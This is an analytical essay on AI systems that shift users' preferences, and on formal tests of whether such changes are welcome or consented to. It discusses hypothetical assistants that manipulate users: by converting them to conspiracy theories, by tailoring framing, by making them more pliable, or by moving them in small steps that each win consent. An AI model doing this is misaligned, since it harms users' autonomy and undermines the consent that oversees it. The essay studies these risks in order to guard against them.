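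This doesn't work if the same action changes one person and not another. Suppose two viewers with the same values watch the same documentary, and it changes one viewer's values but not the other's. If the outside world is otherwise the same, their original selves must score both outcomes the same. Developers could avoid this problem by including each viewer's cognitive state in the state of the world.

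Carroll and colleagues suggest a more direct solution, which is to let reward functions evaluate changes of reward function, but they don't develop it. A simple version would add a second term to the total:

V_θ(π) = E_π [ Σ_t ( R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) + M_θ(θ_t, θ_{t+1}, c_t) ) ].

M_θ is the score a person in state θ gives to changing from θ_t to θ_{t+1} by method c_t, such as argument, practice or flattery. It is zero when nothing changes. All four tests can use V_θ in place of EU_θ.

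Bob and Diana, whose cases were mathematically identical, can now get different answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original Bob assigns −1,200 to becoming a conspiracy theorist, while the tired Diana, who would love to be active, assigns +1,200 to becoming active. Over ten steps, the earlier self's total for the AI's plan is −2,200 for Bob and +200 for Diana. Inaction is worth 100 to each of them, so Diana approves of the nudging and Bob still rejects the conspiracy theories.

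If each change gets a single score, however, the gains from a long enough plan can outweigh any fixed objection, just as they could make up for the points an AI lost by converting Bob. By his original standard, the man who drinks too little gains 1 point for each step on which he drinks two units. If he gives −20 to being frightened into it, he rejects a plan that lasts ten steps but accepts one that lasts a hundred.

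Kanwal and Tran avoid this by treating meta-preferences as limits on what the AI may do rather than as part of the score. No amount of later benefit can then override an objection. The drawback is that a weak wish not to change blocks a plan just as much as a strong one.

To use either version, developers have to find out which changes people would welcome. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* argues that economists should collect data on people's preferences about their own preferences, because these reveal what people identify with and who they wish to become. It proposes using the data to refine existing rankings of what is good for people. A survey could ask the diner whether they would like to lose their taste for pizza, and whether it would matter to them how that happened.

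People's second-order preferences, meaning their preferences about which preferences to have, can change too. According to Carroll and colleagues, the economist George argued that most changes affect only first-order preferences, so second-order preferences can still serve as a standard as long as the two don't change together. That may hold for most people most of the time, but it fails for Alice, whose assistant got her to eat fast food and also soothed her until she no longer minded being someone who gives in. Letting people score changes to their second-order preferences wouldn't solve the problem, because the higher-order preferences they used to score them could change as well.

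### Approval with other conditions attached

Kanwal and Tran, whose model dates from 2026, combine a later-self test with several other limits. They call the test reflective endorsement and write it as

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε.

Here τ is everything that happened, θ_T is the person's preferences at the end, and D measures their dissatisfaction, which is high if they would now prefer some readily available alternative. The designers choose the tolerance ε.

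This condition alone would allow Bob's conversion, but the AI must also maintain "epistemic integrity", meaning that factual errors in the beliefs that shape someone's preferences must not be expected to grow. Conspiracy theories would normally fail this second condition, and good teaching would pass it. The second condition protects Bob because the theories are false, not because he never agreed to see them. The assistant discussed earlier, which gradually made its user care less about privacy by saying only true things, could satisfy both conditions. Perhaps only a limit on how far preferences may move from a baseline would stop it.

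Another condition limits conflict between the layers of a person's preferences, such as short-term wants, practical goals and lasting values. Kanwal and Tran give the example of people who work long hours to support their families and end up neglecting them. Kanwal and Tran would want the assistant to help such people revise the goal of earning more. But their formula measures only how much the layers disagree, and the disagreement would disappear just as completely if these people stopped caring about their families. Both solutions would therefore score the same unless the formula were combined with some form of consent.

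Kanwal and Tran also mention a version of reflective endorsement that covers a period of time instead of a single moment. This could rule out the plan in which Derek is miserable for years and is consulted only after a pause, if the period includes some of his time as a poet.

### People who choose their own preferences

People sometimes change their own preferences on purpose. *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021) models this as adopting a worldview, which then shapes how people judge their experiences. In the model, people thinking about the future give some weight to their current worldview and some to the one they expect to have. The balance depends on a trait called mindset flexibility.

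In the online appendix, Bernheim and colleagues write one such choice as a formula. A person with worldview α, a number between 0 and 1, picks the new worldview α′ that maximises

(1 − λ) · U(α′, z(α′)) + λ · U(α, z(α′)).

Here z(α′) is what the person would do after adopting the new worldview, and U is how good that looks from a given worldview. λ is the weight on the present worldview, so people with a small λ are more flexible. In the case analysed, the best choice is always at one end of the scale, so nobody chooses a moderate change.

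A woman deciding whether to have a child rates life with a child at 40 now but would rate it at 90 as a mother. She rates her present life at 60. If λ is the weight on her current rating of life with a child and 1 − λ is the weight on her future rating, having the child is worth 40λ + 90(1 − λ) = 90 − 50λ to her, so she chooses it if λ is below 0.6.

If λ is 1, only her present self counts, as in the earlier-self test. If λ is 0, the formula compares the mother's 90 with the childless woman's 60, so each self rates only the life she would actually lead. This differs from the later-self test, which compares the mother's 90 with the 30 that she, as a mother, would give the childless life. Scoring by the current self works the same way as setting λ to 0, and the effect on Bob is the same. Ten steps as a conspiracy theorist would be worth 1,000 − 2,000λ to him, against 100 for staying as he is,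 so he would convert himself if λ were below 0.45.

The theory describes how people choose, and Carroll and colleagues find it unclear what it implies about how people should choose. It comes closer to consent than the scoring methods do, because the person whose preferences change makes the decision. But an AI that used the formula to predict whether someone would agree to a change could get agreement by making that person more flexible. If it lowered the woman's λ from 0.7 to 0.5, the value of having a child would rise from 55 to 65, and her answer would change from no to yes without the AI mentioning children.

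*The view from manywhere* considers someone who has just had a paper rejected and sees a nice dessert on a rainy day. They could go by what they want at that moment, by what an enlightened version of them would want, or by a kind of bargain between their present self and the self they imagine being that afternoon. The article favours the bargain, which is more flexible than giving both selves a veto and might sometimes get Diana off the couch. But the present self has to imagine what the future self would want, and an assistant that describes the future vividly enough could largely determine what they imagine.

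### When the AI can produce the yes

So far, a person's answer has counted as evidence of what they want. Kumar (2024), in *Consent across power differentials*, asks how anyone can respect the wishes of a person over whom they have a lot of control. This is hard because the powerful party can manipulate any sign of those wishes, "even inadvertently". For example, a babysitter may know from experience what a child will notice, feel and ask for in different settings. The babysitter has to choose a setting, and so partly chooses what the child will ask for, even when trying only to do what the child wants.

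Kumar sets aside bad intentions because the problem remains even when the powerful party acts out of love. Power in this sense includes intelligence, speed and knowledge as well as force and allies. An AI can cause this problem without having any intentions. If developers count users' agreement as success, training will favour whatever ways of asking tend to produce it.

One can state the problem as a test, much like the test for whether a learning process is riggable. Let X be the proposed change, and let π stand for everything the AI might do before the person answers. The AI's power over the answer is

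G(X) = max_π P(yes to X | π) − min_π P(yes to X | π).

If G is 0, the AI's choices make no difference to the answer, and if G is 1, the AI decides it. Taken literally, this measure is too strict, because honest explanations also change people's answers. An AI that mentions a serious risk makes a person more likely to refuse, but it hasn't manipulated them. A fairer test would compare only approaches that leave the person with the same accurate information.

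The AI still has a good deal of power over the answer, because it has to choose how to describe the change. Kanwal and Tran cite Kahneman and Tversky's finding that people view a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told the equivalent number who die. Suppose that, out of 1,000 people, 500 would agree to a change however the AI described it, 200 only if it talked about survival, and 100 only if it talked about deaths. If the AI uses the same wording for everyone, either 700 or 600 people agree, a difference of 10 percentage points. If it knows which wording works on whom, it can get anywhere from 500 to 800 people to agree, a range of 30 points. Comparing the two wordings would therefore show only a third of the AI's influence.

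A regulator could limit this power by prescribing the wording, but π also includes everything the AI did earlier, such as two years of conversation, which nobody can standardise.

A low G isn't enough for consent either. People who click away cookie notices agree however the website phrases the question, and someone whom an AI had made thoroughly agreeable would do the same. G would be low because the AI's approach makes no difference to their answer, but they would also agree whatever the AI proposed. A useful test of consent therefore also has to check whether the person would refuse a different proposal, preferably one they clearly had reason to refuse before they met the AI.

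### Making the answer harder to steer

One remedy is to have someone judge a preference change before the AI starts to cause it. Developers could train a model to predict how an AI's behaviour would change someone's preferences, and show the prediction to a judge who hasn't seen the material that causes the change. If a series of videos would make a viewer more extreme, the judge could find this out without watching them. Unlike a penalty on every change, this method allows good changes.

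The viewer could be the judge, which would make this the earlier-self test with a real person answering. If someone else judges, the process is more like ethics committee approval than consent. Either way, the judgment depends on the forecast. In the experiments with hidden aims, language models could predict only roughly how a single conversation would change people's beliefs, and forecasting someone's values over a year is surely harder. A forecast of the outcome alone also omits how the change will happen, so a judge who learns only that someone will come to love jazz can't tell whether this will happen through taking lessons or joining a cult. And if the AI under review writes the forecast, it gains another way to influence the judge's answer.

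A right to withdraw partly makes up for what a forecast misses. Kumar thinks a single round of agreement leaves out much of what respecting someone involves, because people need room to change their minds and to notice things they couldn't have anticipated. But withdrawal and repeated consent both rely on the person as they are at the time, so they protect poorly against slow change. Suppose a user would refuse any single shift of more than 5 points on a 100-point scale, and an assistant moves them 4 points a month, asking each time. The user agrees every month and after two years has moved 96 points. If the user had set a total limit of 10 points at the start, the assistant would have had to stop after two months.

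Asking repeatedly is more useful against ordinary fickleness. Suppose someone who doesn't really want a change would still say yes one day in five. If their answers on different days are independent, the chance of three yeses in three days is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. However, someone who does want the change, and says yes nine days in ten, would say yes all three times only 73 per cent of the time. If the assistant talks to the user between the questions, the answers are no longer independent, and the third yes may add little evidence to the first.

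Independent advice works best against the AI's choice of wording. If an adviser gives every user both the survival and the death figures, the AI has much less to gain from choosing which one to present. The AI's earlier influence on the user's values is harder to counter, though an adviser who knew the user before that influence may at least notice the change and point it out.

Kumar suspects that the only true solution may be to reduce the difference in power and make decisions jointly, but doubts that the difference can ever disappear completely. It remains unclear how such unequal parties would make decisions together. Developers of an AI assistant could start by limiting what it remembers about its user, or by keeping it out of any conversation about changing the user's values. Limiting its memory would also make it worse at ordinary tasks, and keeping it out of those conversations would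 rule out a therapy chatbot that someone had asked to help them change.
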